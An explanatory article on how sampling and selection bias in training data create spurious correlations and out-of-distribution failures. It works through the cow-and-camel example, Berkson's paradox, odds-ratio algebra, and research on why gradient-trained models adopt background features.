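# Sampling bias and out-of-distribution failure: how unrepresentative training data creates spurious correlations, and why more data does not remove them

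## Training data, deployment data and the assumption that they match

Sampling bias in machine learning means choosing training examples that do not represent the conditions in which people will use the model. It is a common cause of out-of-distribution (OOD) failure, which is a loss of accuracy on data from a distribution other than the training distribution. A skewed training set can contain a correlation between some feature of the input and the correct answer that does not exist elsewhere, and a model that relies on this correlation makes mistakes wherever it is absent. Researchers have found such failures in fields including medical imaging and photo recognition, and economists were working on a version of the problem in the 1970s.

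The standard illustration is a set of three photographs in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), shown with the output of a commercial image-tagging service. For cows on an alpine pasture, the service returned the tag "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident tags included water, beach and seashore but no animal. For another seaside photograph, the most specific animal tag was "mammal". Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, and the paper's measurements came from wildlife cameras, but later researchers kept citing the cow example.

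*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures come from green pastures and most of the camel pictures from deserts. The network does very well on these pictures but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel".

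### Learning from examples

Supervised learning starts from pairs (x, y), where x is an input, here a photograph, and y is its label, "cow" or "camel". A model is a function f with adjustable parameters that turns x into a guess at y. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) scores each guess, in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the n examples as small as possible:

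R_emp(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This average is called the empirical risk, and the procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It can fairly be called "ordinary training", since most other methods start as modifications of it. If the photographs come from several places, ordinary training pools them and ignores where each one came from.

The loss that matters is the expected loss on the photographs the model will be given in use. Let P_train be the probability distribution of photograph and label pairs in the training data, and P_deploy the corresponding distribution in use. Ordinary training is a reasonable way to get low loss in deployment if every example, in training and in use, is drawn independently from the same distribution. Such examples are called "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Tamang, Bouadjenek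 and colleagues (2025), explains that under this assumption the empirical risk (the average loss on the training sample) approaches the true risk (the expected loss over the distribution) as the sample grows, so a model that does well on one will do about as well on the other.

Without the assumption, the loss in deployment has an additional part:

R_deploy(f) = R_emp(f) + [R_train(f) − R_emp(f)] + [R_deploy(f) − R_train(f)]

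Here R_train and R_deploy are the expected losses under the two distributions. The first bracket is the error from having a finite sample, and classical learning theory is largely about keeping it small. The second bracket is the error from the mismatch between the distributions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, states that a low training loss never unconditionally implies a low loss on a new distribution. The conditions under which the data were collected must be related in some way to the conditions in which the model is used.

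### Spurious, stable, and representative of what

Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that the cow photographs come from two countries. In one, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture; in the other, 90% do. Each country is an environment, meaning a source or condition of data collection with its own distribution, as a single hospital or camera could also be. The link between "cow" and "green" is strong in both countries but varies in strength, so grass is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in deployment. Cows have the same shape in both countries, so shape is a stable feature, one whose relation to the label does not change between them.

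Statisticians use "spurious" somewhat differently, to describe a correlation that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but the correlation will still hold next year, so either can be used to predict the other. A correlation that is not causal can therefore be useful for prediction, as long as it lasts.

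Cows really do spend their time on grass, but a collection of cow photographs full of grass can still be biased. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that already exist in the world from those that a particular dataset induces, such as a signature that happens to accompany one kind of bird in the collected images. The cow photographs probably contain some of both, since *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) traces many such links simply to where animals graze. Whether the collection is biased depends on its intended use, so it can't be judged from the collection alone. A faithful sample of Swiss dairy cows is representative for an app that Swiss dairy farmers will use but biased for a camera on a beach.

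A selection variable S makes this exact. Take the population of photographs the model will meet, and let S = 1 if a photograph enters the training data and S = 0 if it does not. Then

P_train(x, y) = P(S = 1 | x, y) · P_deploy(x, y) / P(S = 1)

The training and deployment distributions match if every photograph is equally likely to be selected for training, but not if a photograph of a cow on grass is more likely to be selected than one of a cow on sand.

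### What sampling bias is not, and where the lines blur

In *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022) sort out-of-distribution problems into covariate shift, mechanism shift and sampling bias. As mechanical engineers, they wanted models that predict how a block of material deforms, and they built a test for each category.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs between training and deployment, while P(y | x), the probability of each label for a given input, stays the same. In one example, the training pictures of dogs are photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the test pictures are sketches. The correct label is still "dog", but the pixels are unlike those in the training pictures.

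Mechanism shift, more often called concept shift in machine learning, is a change in the relationship between input and output. Yuan and colleagues use examples from physics, such as classical mechanics, which is accurate until velocities approach the speed of light. A model fitted only to slow objects has no data on what happens at those speeds. In the cow example, the mechanism would shift if a farm registry decided to reserve "cow" for females that have calved. The same photograph of a heifer would then need a different label, and the model could not have learned this from the animal's shape.

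Their third category, sampling bias, covers training data that do not represent the data the model will work on. They add that it can introduce spurious correlations between inputs and outputs, such as the one between grass and cows.

Chance correlations belong to none of these categories, though people often confuse them with sampling bias. Suppose half of all cow photographs in the population show grass. In a random sample of ten, eight or more will show grass about 5% of the time, and a model could learn a link that arose by chance. In a random sample of 10,000, the proportion will usually fall between 49% and 51%. But if the collector visits only farms where 90% of cow photographs show grass, the proportion in a sample of 10,000 will be very close to 90%. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists sampling noise among the issues it groups under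 selection bias. That is defensible as a list of where spurious links come from, but it combines an error that shrinks as the sample grows with one that does not.

The division by Yuan and colleagues is a convenient one, and its categories overlap. They list as covariate shift a well-known dataset, Waterbirds, in which most training pictures of waterbirds have water behind them and most test pictures have land. That is the cow problem with feathers. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, had already offered a tidier arrangement, in which selection bias is a cause of shift and not a type of shift at all. Which type it causes depends on the selection rule:

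| What the chance of selection depends on | Example | Shift that can result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input nor label | A random tenth of all photographs | None |
| The input only | Sharp, well-lit photographs of any animal | Covariate shift |
| The label only | Every camel, one cow in ten | Prior probability shift (a change in how common each label is) |
| Input and label together | Cows if on grass, camels if on sand | Covariate, prior probability or concept shift, or several at once |

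The last row can also be read as covariate shift, which would put it in the second row. Anyone can tell from a photograph whether the animal is a cow, so a rule about the animal and the background is, strictly, a rule about the photograph. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that the covariate shift assumption holds whenever the input determines the label with certainty, even if the label causes the input.

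A model that relies on the background can fail in deployment even when the correct label for every photograph stays the same. Suppose the training data contains equal numbers of cows and camels, with 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels on grass. Cows then make up 90% of the grass pictures. If both animals appear on grass half the time in deployment, that share falls to 50%. This is covariate shift with respect to the full image, because each image keeps its correct label, but concept shift with respect to the grass, because the probability that a grass picture shows a cow has changed.

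*An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) puts this into a formula. Let I(a; b) stand for the number of bits of information that a carries about b. Then

I(x, y; S) = I(x; S) + I(y; S | x)

The left side is the total shift due to selection, the first term on the right is covariate shift, and the second is concept shift. The split depends on which features x includes. Dropping an unstable feature can reduce concept shift, and dropping a stable one can increase it. Whether biased selection does damage therefore depends partly on which features the model ends up using.

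Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out that some covariate shifts cannot come from selection, because selection can only remove or favour what is already in the population. Sampling unevenly from a population of sketches, for example, cannot produce cartoons or paintings. Selection can also be hard to distinguish from a change of mechanism in practice. If selection depends on a hidden variable that input and label both influence, a change in that variable alone can look like a change in the mechanisms behind the input and label. The method in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) needs data from several contexts to identify which kind of bias is present.

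### From surveys to machine learning

The problem is older than image datasets. People who choose to answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Economists had the same difficulty with wages, because a sample of women's earnings includes only women who took jobs, and the pay on offer influences who takes one. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, Heckman (1979) treated this bias as the kind caused by omitting a relevant variable from a regression, and showed that an estimate of how selection works can supply the missing variable. He applied the idea to women's labour supply.

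Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, explain the effect with an example from American income experiments of the 1970s, which enrolled only families below an income limit. A researcher who used such a sample, with a limit of $15,000, to estimate how much schooling raises income would get too low a figure, because the limit excludes well-educated people unless they earn unusually little for their education. Selecting people by education (the input) instead of income (the outcome) would not have biased the estimate, provided that each year of schooling adds the same amount to income throughout the range. Lenders have the same problem because they see repayment records only for the applicants they accepted.

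Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, brought the selection variable into the study of classifiers. Zadrozny argued for concentrating on the case where selection depends only on the input, which requires the inputs to include everything that affected selection. A model of a drug's side effects, for example, would need as inputs whatever the doctors considered in deciding whom to treat. Where selection depends on both input and label, Zadrozny saw no hope of learning the right mapping without extra information about how selection worked.

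The terminology took longer to settle. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found published definitions of covariate shift that require P(y | x) to stay fixed and one that requires it to change. In the work on images after 2018, Arjovsky and colleagues objected to the routine practice of shuffling data before dividing it into training and test sets. They argued that shuffling destroys the record of how relations differ from one source to another, which is the evidence that could distinguish the cow from the grass. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the much larger models that companies train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks, still defines distribution shift as a difference between the training and test distributions.

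This leaves the questions of why the failure happens at all and what would remove it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, observe that models trained in the ordinary way rely on the background even in tasks where the animal's shape is enough to get every label right. The explanation therefore cannot simply be that the model needed the background. The second question arises because another ten thousand photographs from the same pastures would have the same grass in them.

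## How selecting examples creates a correlation

A classifier estimates P(y | x), the probability of each label for a given input. From a selected dataset it can learn only P(y | x, S = 1), the same probability among the examples that entered the training data, as *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022) points out. Bayes' rule relates the two. An example with input x has label y and also enters the data with probability P(y | x) · P(S = 1 | x, y). Dividing by the chance that an example with input x enters at all gives

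P(y | x, S = 1) = P(y | x) · P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | x)

The denominator is the average chance of selection for input x over its possible labels. If examples with input x and label y have a higher chance than this average, the label will be too common among the selected examples with input x. If they have a lower chance, it will be too rare.

### Four kinds of selection

If a collector keeps a random tenth of all photographs, the numerator and denominator of the selection term both equal 0.1 and cancel, so the sample is smaller but follows the same distribution.

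The two terms also cancel when selection depends only on the input, because the label then doesn't affect whether a given photograph is selected. A preference for sharp, well-lit pictures therefore causes only covariate shift. If an input is never selected, however, both terms are zero and the data contain no information about its label. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) rules this out by assuming that every object in the population has some chance of selection, a condition known as overlap.

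Selection on the label is easier to follow in odds. The odds of "cow" for a photograph are P(cow | x) / P(camel | x). Writing the formula once for each animal and dividing one by the other removes the denominator:

odds(cow | x, S = 1) = odds(cow | x) · P(S = 1 | x, cow) / P(S = 1 | x, camel)

A collector who keeps every camel and one cow in ten multiplies the odds of "cow" by 0.1 for every photograph. A picture with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of a cow drops to 2 to 1, and one with odds of 5 to 1 drops to 1 to 2, so a model trained on the sample would call the second picture a camel. Because the factor is the same for every photograph, the photographs keep their order from most to least cow-like, and multiplying the odds by 10 corrects them all. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, call this kind of prior probability shift "target shift".

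When selection depends on both input and label, it multiplies the odds of a label by a factor that can differ between inputs. *How to be fair?* (2024) examines records about people, where the chance of keeping a record depends on the person's group and outcome. Selection multiplies each group's odds of a good outcome by a factor specific to that group. A model trained on these records can therefore learn a difference between two groups that comes only from their different selection factors.

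*Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) lists the names statisticians use for these cases when they work on missing data. Confusingly, selection based on the input is called "missing at random", while truly random selection is called "missing completely at random".

### The odds ratio

To see whether selection has linked the animal to the background, compare the odds of "cow" on grass with the odds of "cow" on sand. The first divided by the second is the odds ratio. A value of 1 means that the background carries no information about the animal. Applying the odds formula to each background and dividing gives

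OR_sample = OR_population · [s(cow, grass) · s(camel, sand)] / [s(camel, grass) · s(cow, sand)]

where s(cow, grass) is the probability that a photograph of a cow on grass enters the data, and so on. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, describe the result as well known in epidemiology, where whole studies depend on who enrols. The factor contains only selection probabilities. How common cows or grassy places are makes no difference to it, and neither does the size of the sample.

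If selection factorises, so that s(x, y) = g(x) · h(y) for some function g of the background and h of the animal, each of the four values of g and h appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, and the factor is 1. A collector can therefore favour both cows and grass without creating a correlation between them. For example, suppose a population has equal numbers of all four combinations, and the selection probabilities are 0.8 for cows on grass, 0.4 for cows on sand, 0.2 for camels on grass and 0.1 for camels on sand. More than half of the sample is cows on grass, but cows appear in 80% of the grass pictures and 80% of the sand pictures, so the background does not help predict the animal.

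What creates an association is an interaction: the preference for grass has to be a different multiple for cows than for camels. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*, write this as

log P(S = 1 | X, Y) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY

and show that selection multiplies the odds ratio by exp(δ₃). The coefficients δ₁ and δ₂, however large, do nothing to it. They extended the result from yes-or-no outcomes to continuous ones, where selection shifts the slope of a linear regression by δ₃ times the variance of the errors. Risk ratios (one probability divided by another) behave less well, and can change even when δ₃ is zero.

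The factor by which selection multiplies an odds ratio can also be close to 1. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* examined the association between smoking and having a proctoscopic examination among people who had agreed to let researchers link their answers to an insurance database. The odds ratio was 0.76 among those who agreed and 0.69 in the entire dataset, so the factor was about 1.1.

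### Berkson's hospital

A collider is a common effect of two variables, so called because the arrows from its two causes collide at it in a causal diagram. When S is a collider, looking only at cases with S = 1 can make its causes statistically dependent even if they are independent in the population. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) argues that essentially this structure underlies a range of biases in epidemiology, including those caused by badly chosen control groups and by patients dropping out of a study.

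*Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) gives the classic example. At the time, some doctors were removing gallbladders to treat diabetes. As Downey retells the argument in *Jumping to Conclusions*, Berkson imagined a population in which 1% of people have diabetes, 3% have an inflamed gallbladder, and neither condition affects the chance of the other. Because either condition can put a person in hospital, a researcher who looks only at hospital patients may find the two associated.

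Nguyen and colleagues adapted two of Berkson's cases, with ten million people in the population and different chances of admission:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of admission with neither condition | 0.41% | 0.5% |
| With diabetes only | 0.56% | 5.5% |
| With gallbladder disease only | 0.45% | 3.0% |
| With both | 0.93% | 10.2% |
| Odds ratio in the population | 1 | 1 |
| Odds ratio in the hospital | 1.50 | 0.31 |

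In the second case, diabetes alone makes admission 11 times as likely, and gallbladder disease alone makes it 6 times as likely. The odds ratio would stay at 1 only if having both made admission 66 times as likely, which would be a 33% chance. The actual chance is 10.2%, so people with both conditions are under-represented in the hospital, and each disease appears to protect against the other. In the first case, multiplying the two effects gives a 0.61% chance of admission, but the actual chance for people with both conditions is 0.93%, so they are over-represented and the false association is positive.

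Popular accounts of Berkson's paradox usually mention only negative correlations, which have a simple explanation. A hospital patient who doesn't have one disease must be there for some other reason, perhaps a second disease. That reasoning is guaranteed to hold only if nothing besides the two diseases leads to admission. *Beyond Berkson* (2025) shows that adding a third disease can make the correlation positive.

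Berkson's figures were hypothetical, but Sackett found the effect in real patients in 1979. The *Collider bias* entry in the online Catalog of Bias gives the numbers. Among 257 people who had been in hospital, those with respiratory disease were much more likely to also have a disease of the bones, joints or muscles, with an odds ratio of 4.06. Among 2,783 people from the general population, the odds ratio was 1.06. The hospital group was small, so 4.06 is a rough figure. The hospital finding had looked plausible because people who can't move about easily might well develop lung trouble.

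Some hospital studies avoid this problem. In 1954, when much of the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer came from hospitals, Kraus's *The Use of Hospital Data* argued that suspicion of such studies had gone too far. Kraus imagined a population in which 60% of people smoke and smoking has no connection with lung cancer. Half of those with lung cancer are in hospital, and so are 0.5% of everyone else, whether or not they smoke. Admission depends only on the disease, so its probability factorises, and 60% of hospital patients smoke, both among those with lung cancer and among those without it. This result depends on Kraus's assumption that smoking does not by itself send anyone to hospital.

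Kraus also gave an example of selection hiding a real association. In it, 80% of lung cancer patients smoke, compared with 60% of other people. But smokers are also more prone to the diseases in the hospital's comparison group, and 1.4% of them are in hospital with one, compared with 0.5% of non-smokers. The selection factor of 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, cuts the odds ratio from 2.67 to 0.95, so the smokers' excess of lung cancer disappears from the hospital's records.

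In Downey's example using SAT scores, stricter selection lowers the correlation and eventually makes it negative. In a sample of about 1,400 young Americans, scores on the verbal and mathematics sections of the SAT, a college admission test, had a correlation of 0.73. Downey then imagined colleges that admit everyone above some total score. With a threshold of 700 out of 1600, the correlation among admitted students was 0.69. At 1200 it was about zero, and at 1320 it was −0.33. A student who barely reaches a high total with a weak verbal score must have a strong mathematics score. Anyone who studied only the students at the strictest college would conclude that being better at one skill makes a student worse at the other.

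Selection can make two variables correlated even when it depends only on other variables related to them. *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (2022) describes police data drawn from a population in which a person's race and the outcome to be predicted are independent. Entry into the data depends on how regularly police patrol the neighbourhood and on sociocultural traits. The traits are related to race, and the neighbourhood is related to the outcome. Selecting on both makes race predictive of the outcome in the records.

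Image collections are filtered in a similar way. *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (2020) compares data collection to rejection sampling, a procedure that draws candidates and discards some of them, and counts the photos people chose not to take among the rejected examples. Tourists who photograph camels against dunes but not on a hotel lawn are selecting on animal and background together.

### Confounding and features that the label generates

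Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the link between cows and grass in their example to selection bias, but such a link can also arise in other ways. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) distinguish three mechanisms and simulate each in text classification.

Two mechanisms can create a spurious correlation in the population itself, so that even a perfectly random sample would contain it. The first is confounding, in which a common cause influences both the label and the spurious feature. In the cow example, climate may be a confounder, because dry regions have more camels and more sand. In the second mechanism, the label causes the feature. Farmers put ear tags on cows, so an ear tag predicts "cow", and a model that relies on ear tags will fail on a farm that doesn't use them.

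The third mechanism, selection on a collider, changes only how often each combination of animal and background appears in the data. A random sample would not contain the correlation, so comparing the dataset with one could, in principle, distinguish selection from the other two mechanisms. In practice, few people have a random sample, and one dataset can contain all three mechanisms.

*Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* notes that confounding and collider bias require opposite remedies. To remove confounding, an analyst has to hold the common cause fixed, for example by comparing cows and camels within a single climate. To avoid collider bias, the analyst must not condition on the common effect. A selected dataset is already conditioned on it, because every example has S = 1, so correcting the bias requires information from outside the sample, such as the selection probabilities.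 Epidemiologists who have these probabilities can divide the observed odds ratio by the selection factor, as *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* explains. That work concerned severe COVID-19, however, and some patients had never reached a hospital, so some of the probabilities had to come from plausible estimates.

### Cows and camels with numbers

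A small version of the cow problem isolates the effect of selection. In the population, cows and camels are equally common, as are grass and sand, and animal and background are independent. A collector starts with 10,000 photographs, 2,500 of each combination, and keeps each aligned example (a cow on grass or a camel on sand) with probability 0.9 and each misaligned example (a cow on sand or a camel on grass) with probability 0.1.

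On average the training data then contain:

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 2,250 | 250 |
| Camels | 250 | 2,250 |

Half of these 5,000 photographs show cows and half show grass, as in the population, so counting the animals and backgrounds separately would not reveal a problem. But the odds ratio between cows and grass has risen from 1 in the population to (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 81 in the sample.

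The model can also use the animal's shape as a cue. Shape indicates the correct animal only 80% of the time, perhaps because the pictures are blurry or the animals are far away. This accuracy is the same whatever the background and whether or not the collector kept the photograph.

The choice between cues matters only when they indicate different animals, which happens in 1,300 of the 5,000 training photographs. Of these, 900 are aligned photographs in which the shape cue is wrong, and 400 are misaligned photographs in which it is right. Following the background gives 900 correct answers, compared with 400 for following the shape, so the most accurate rule for the training data uses only the background.

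Calculating with odds gives the same rule. A cow-like shape multiplies the odds of "cow" by 4, because shape is right four times as often as it is wrong. Grass multiplies the odds by 9 in the sample but leaves them unchanged in the population. For a camel-like shape on grass, the odds are therefore 9 to 4 in favour of a cow in the sample, but 4 to 1 in favour of a camel in the population.

| | Training sample | Population | Pairing reversed |
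|---|---|---|---|
| Share of aligned photographs | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Accuracy of the background rule | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Accuracy of the shape rule | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The last column describes a place where cows mostly stand on sand and camels on grass. There the background rule does far worse than a coin toss, while the shape rule is as accurate as before. But a developer who compared the two rules on photographs from the training sample would pick the background rule, because it scores ten percentage points higher on them.

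Milder selection would have reversed that choice. If the collector had kept aligned photographs with probability 0.7 and misaligned ones with probability 0.3, the background would be right only 70% of the time in the sample, and the shape rule would be more accurate. The two rules are equally accurate when 80% of the sample is aligned. Below that level, the sample still distorts the model's confidence. With 70% aligned, a model that has learned the sample's probabilities would assign the label indicated by the shape a probability of about 90% when the cues agree and 63% when they disagree. In the population, the correct probability is 80% in both cases.

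### Two regimes

Given a blurry shape and a background that is right nine times in ten, the background rule is the best rule available for the training data. A perfect learner with unlimited examples from the same collector would learn the same rule, because selection has changed which predictor is optimal. This is the first regime, and it arises when the stable feature is noisy, leaving some uncertainty about the label that the spurious feature can reduce. A better algorithm for minimising average error on the sample would only find the background rule more reliably. Changing the result requires changing the objective, for instance by giving the misaligned photographs more weight.

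Now suppose that the pictures are sharp and the shape cue is always right. If a photograph certainly shows a cow, P(cow | x) = 1, and its average chance of selection equals its chance of selection as a cow. The fraction in the selection formula is therefore 1, and the label stays certain. In the training sample, the shape rule now scores 100% and the background rule still scores 90%. Selection has not changed the optimal predictor, and a perfect learner would find it.

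This is the second regime, in which the stable feature determines the label but a real learner may miss it. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) contains an artificial cow and camel problem of this kind. The numbers that describe the animal separate cows from camels cleanly, but they are a hundred times smaller than those that describe the background, so a model has to put very large weights on them to use them. Nagarajan and colleagues asked why networks rely on backgrounds they don't need in tasks like this, and the reasons lie in how training proceeds.

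The second regime also depends on overlap. If the collector keeps no misaligned photographs, the shape rule and the background rule both score 100% on the training data, so the data give no basis for choosing between them. With a handful of misaligned photographs, the shape rule scores only slightly higher, so a learner can ignore those photographs with almost no loss of training accuracy.

Which regime applies depends on the task and on what information the model receives. A daylight photograph of a cow a few metres away is enough to identify the animal, but a night-time picture of the same cow half hidden behind a bush may not be. A dataset with both kinds of picture belongs partly to each regime, and replacing a good camera with a poor one can move it from the second to the first. Berkson's diseases were in the first regime because having an inflamed gallbladder never establishes whether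 a person has diabetes.

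## Why learning algorithms adopt the spurious feature

In the first regime, models use the background because the shape cue is noisy. This doesn't explain why they also use it in the second regime, where the shape identifies every animal. Nagarajan and colleagues studied the second regime by removing from their tasks every complication that could force a model to use the spurious feature.

In these tasks the stable feature always determines the label and has the same distribution in training and deployment. The spurious feature takes only two values, such as +1 for grass and −1 for sand. With y = +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, a linear classifier computes

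h(x) = w_stable · x_stable + w_sp · x_sp + b

and predicts "cow" if h(x) is positive. The larger w_sp is, the more the classifier relies on the background.

The margin of an example is y · h(x), which is positive if the prediction is right. Many sets of weights may give every training example a margin of at least 1. Of these, the maximum-margin classifier has the smallest norm ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, slowly approaches this classifier if some linear classifier gets every training example right.

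Suppose that every cow has a shape score of exactly +1 and every camel −1. The data then contain only four kinds of example, and the maximum-margin classifier gives the background no weight, even if 99% of the animals appear on their usual background. Classifiers trained on real images do use the background, so this simplified example must omit whatever causes them to do so. Nagarajan and colleagues identified two causes, which they called the geometric skew and the statistical skew.

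### The geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues found that fitting more examples with the stable feature alone takes a larger weight norm, both for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and for small photographs (CIFAR-10). They suspected that this happens because larger samples contain rarer and harder cases. Misaligned examples are few, so fitting only those takes a much smaller norm than fitting the whole dataset, and this gap is called the geometric skew.

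For example, suppose cows on grass have shape scores as low as 0.5, while the few cows on sand all score at least 2, with the camels as mirror images. A classifier that uses only shape needs a shape weight of 2 to reach a margin of 1 on every example. But a shape weight of 0.8 and a background weight of 0.6 also work. The hardest cow on grass gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 1, and the hardest cow on sand gets 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 = 1. The norm of these weights is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, half that of the shape-only solution, so the maximum-margin classifier uses the background. In deployment, a cow on sand with a shape score of 0.5 gets 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the classifier misclassifies it as a camel.

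The general result depends on the ratio κ = ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖. Here w_min is the smallest set of weights that fits the misaligned examples by the stable feature alone, and w_all is the smallest that fits all the examples that way. Leaving out some small correction terms, the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√κ ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/κ − 1

If κ is 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6. Switching the background then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified. If κ is 0.9, the background weight is at most 0.11.

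The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues found failures that fit the same reasoning in a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network. They drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10 photographs, using a different pattern for each of the ten classes. The pattern matched the class in half of the training images, and the remaining images had one of the other nine patterns. The network's accuracy dropped by roughly 10 percentage points or more out of distribution.

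A second experiment used 18,000 photographs of cats and dogs, all tinted blue except for about 20 tinted green. The tint was unrelated to the species, but accuracy fell by at least about 20 points when all the test pictures were green. Subtracting the green channel from the blue one leaves a copy of the picture at about 90% of its original strength, positive in blue pictures and negative in green ones, so the copy predicts the species in nearly all the training data but misleads in the test. Accuracy fell less when 10% of the training pictures were green. A developer who looked only for objects or colours that occur with one label would have missed this spurious feature.

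### The statistical skew

The four-point data have no geometric skew, and yet gradient descent leaves some weight on the background even after long training. Nagarajan and colleagues solved this case exactly for the exponential loss, exp(−y · h(x)), which behaves much like the losses in common use. If training starts from zero weights and a share p of the examples is aligned, then after training time t

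w_stable + w_sp = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_stable − w_sp = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

The equations give these values for the ratio of the background weight to the shape weight:

| Training time t | 90% aligned | 60% aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

At the start, every example has the same loss, so the aligned majority pushes the background weight up at a rate of 2p − 1, where p is the fraction of aligned examples. The updates shrink as the loss falls. The background weight levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.1 when p is 0.9, and never comes back down. It becomes less important only because the shape weight keeps growing, and that growth is so slow that squaring the training time just halves the ratio of background weight to shape weight.

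Here the classifier still labels all four kinds of example correctly. Its leftover weight on the background causes mistakes when shapes are fainter or backgrounds are stronger in deployment than in the training data.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues needed data with a statistical skew but no geometric one. They built a balanced set of 60,000 images by making an aligned and a misaligned copy of each of 30,000 digit images, then duplicated the aligned copies until they outnumbered the misaligned ones 10 to 1. Exact duplicates do not change which classifier has the maximum margin, so any extra reliance on the spurious feature had to come from the course of training. The network trained on the duplicated data was more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than one trained on the balanced set, and a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 had the same result.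 Even the balanced CIFAR-10 set did not produce a fully robust network, and the researchers suspected further causes specific to neural networks.

### Larger models and memorised minorities

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of model size. They enlarged models well beyond the size needed to fit every training example, a condition known as over-parameterisation. Average accuracy improved, but accuracy on minority groups, such as waterbirds photographed on land, could get worse. They found this effect on the Waterbirds dataset and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender.

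The mechanism resembles the geometric skew. A large model can memorise individual photographs by their incidental details, but doing so increases its weight norm. In the earlier collection of 5,000 cow and camel photographs, a model that relies on shape has to memorise the 1,000 in which the shape cue is wrong. A model that relies on background has to memorise only the 500 in which the background doesn't match the animal, so it can fit the data with a smaller weight norm. But memorising one photograph of a cow on sand does not help the model classify the next.

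This finding applies to training that gives minority groups extra weight. Under ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues found poor minority accuracy at every model size. When the groups were equally large, increasing model size helped. When the stable feature is noisy, the selected data favour the spurious one. Extra weight on the minority moves the optimum back towards the stable feature, but a model large enough to memorise the minority examples does not reach that optimum.

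### Simplicity bias

Another explanation is that networks learn the simplest feature that works. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary that separates the labels. A feature needs one piece if its values are low for one label and high for the other, and four if the labels alternate over five bands of values.

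"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" describes experiments on 50-dimensional data in which each coordinate alone was enough to predict the label perfectly. One coordinate needed a decision boundary with a single linear piece, and each of the others needed four. Shuffling a coordinate's values across examples tests whether a trained network uses it. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex ones made no difference. Networks trained on images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck likewise used only the digit.

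In these experiments the features predicted the training labels equally well, so preferring the simple one did not lower training accuracy. But Shah and colleagues also made the simple coordinate noisy, so it could predict at most 95% of the labels, and the networks still ignored the complex coordinates that could predict all of them. This is a clear case of the second regime. A preference for simple features cannot be the whole explanation, though, because in the tasks of Nagarajan and colleagues the stable feature also needed only one straight piece.

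A network can learn even a rare spurious feature. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern of random pixels to a few training images of a single class. One to three such images, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000, were enough to make networks noticeably more likely to predict that class for other images with the pattern. The pattern never appeared with another class in training, so there were no misaligned examples.

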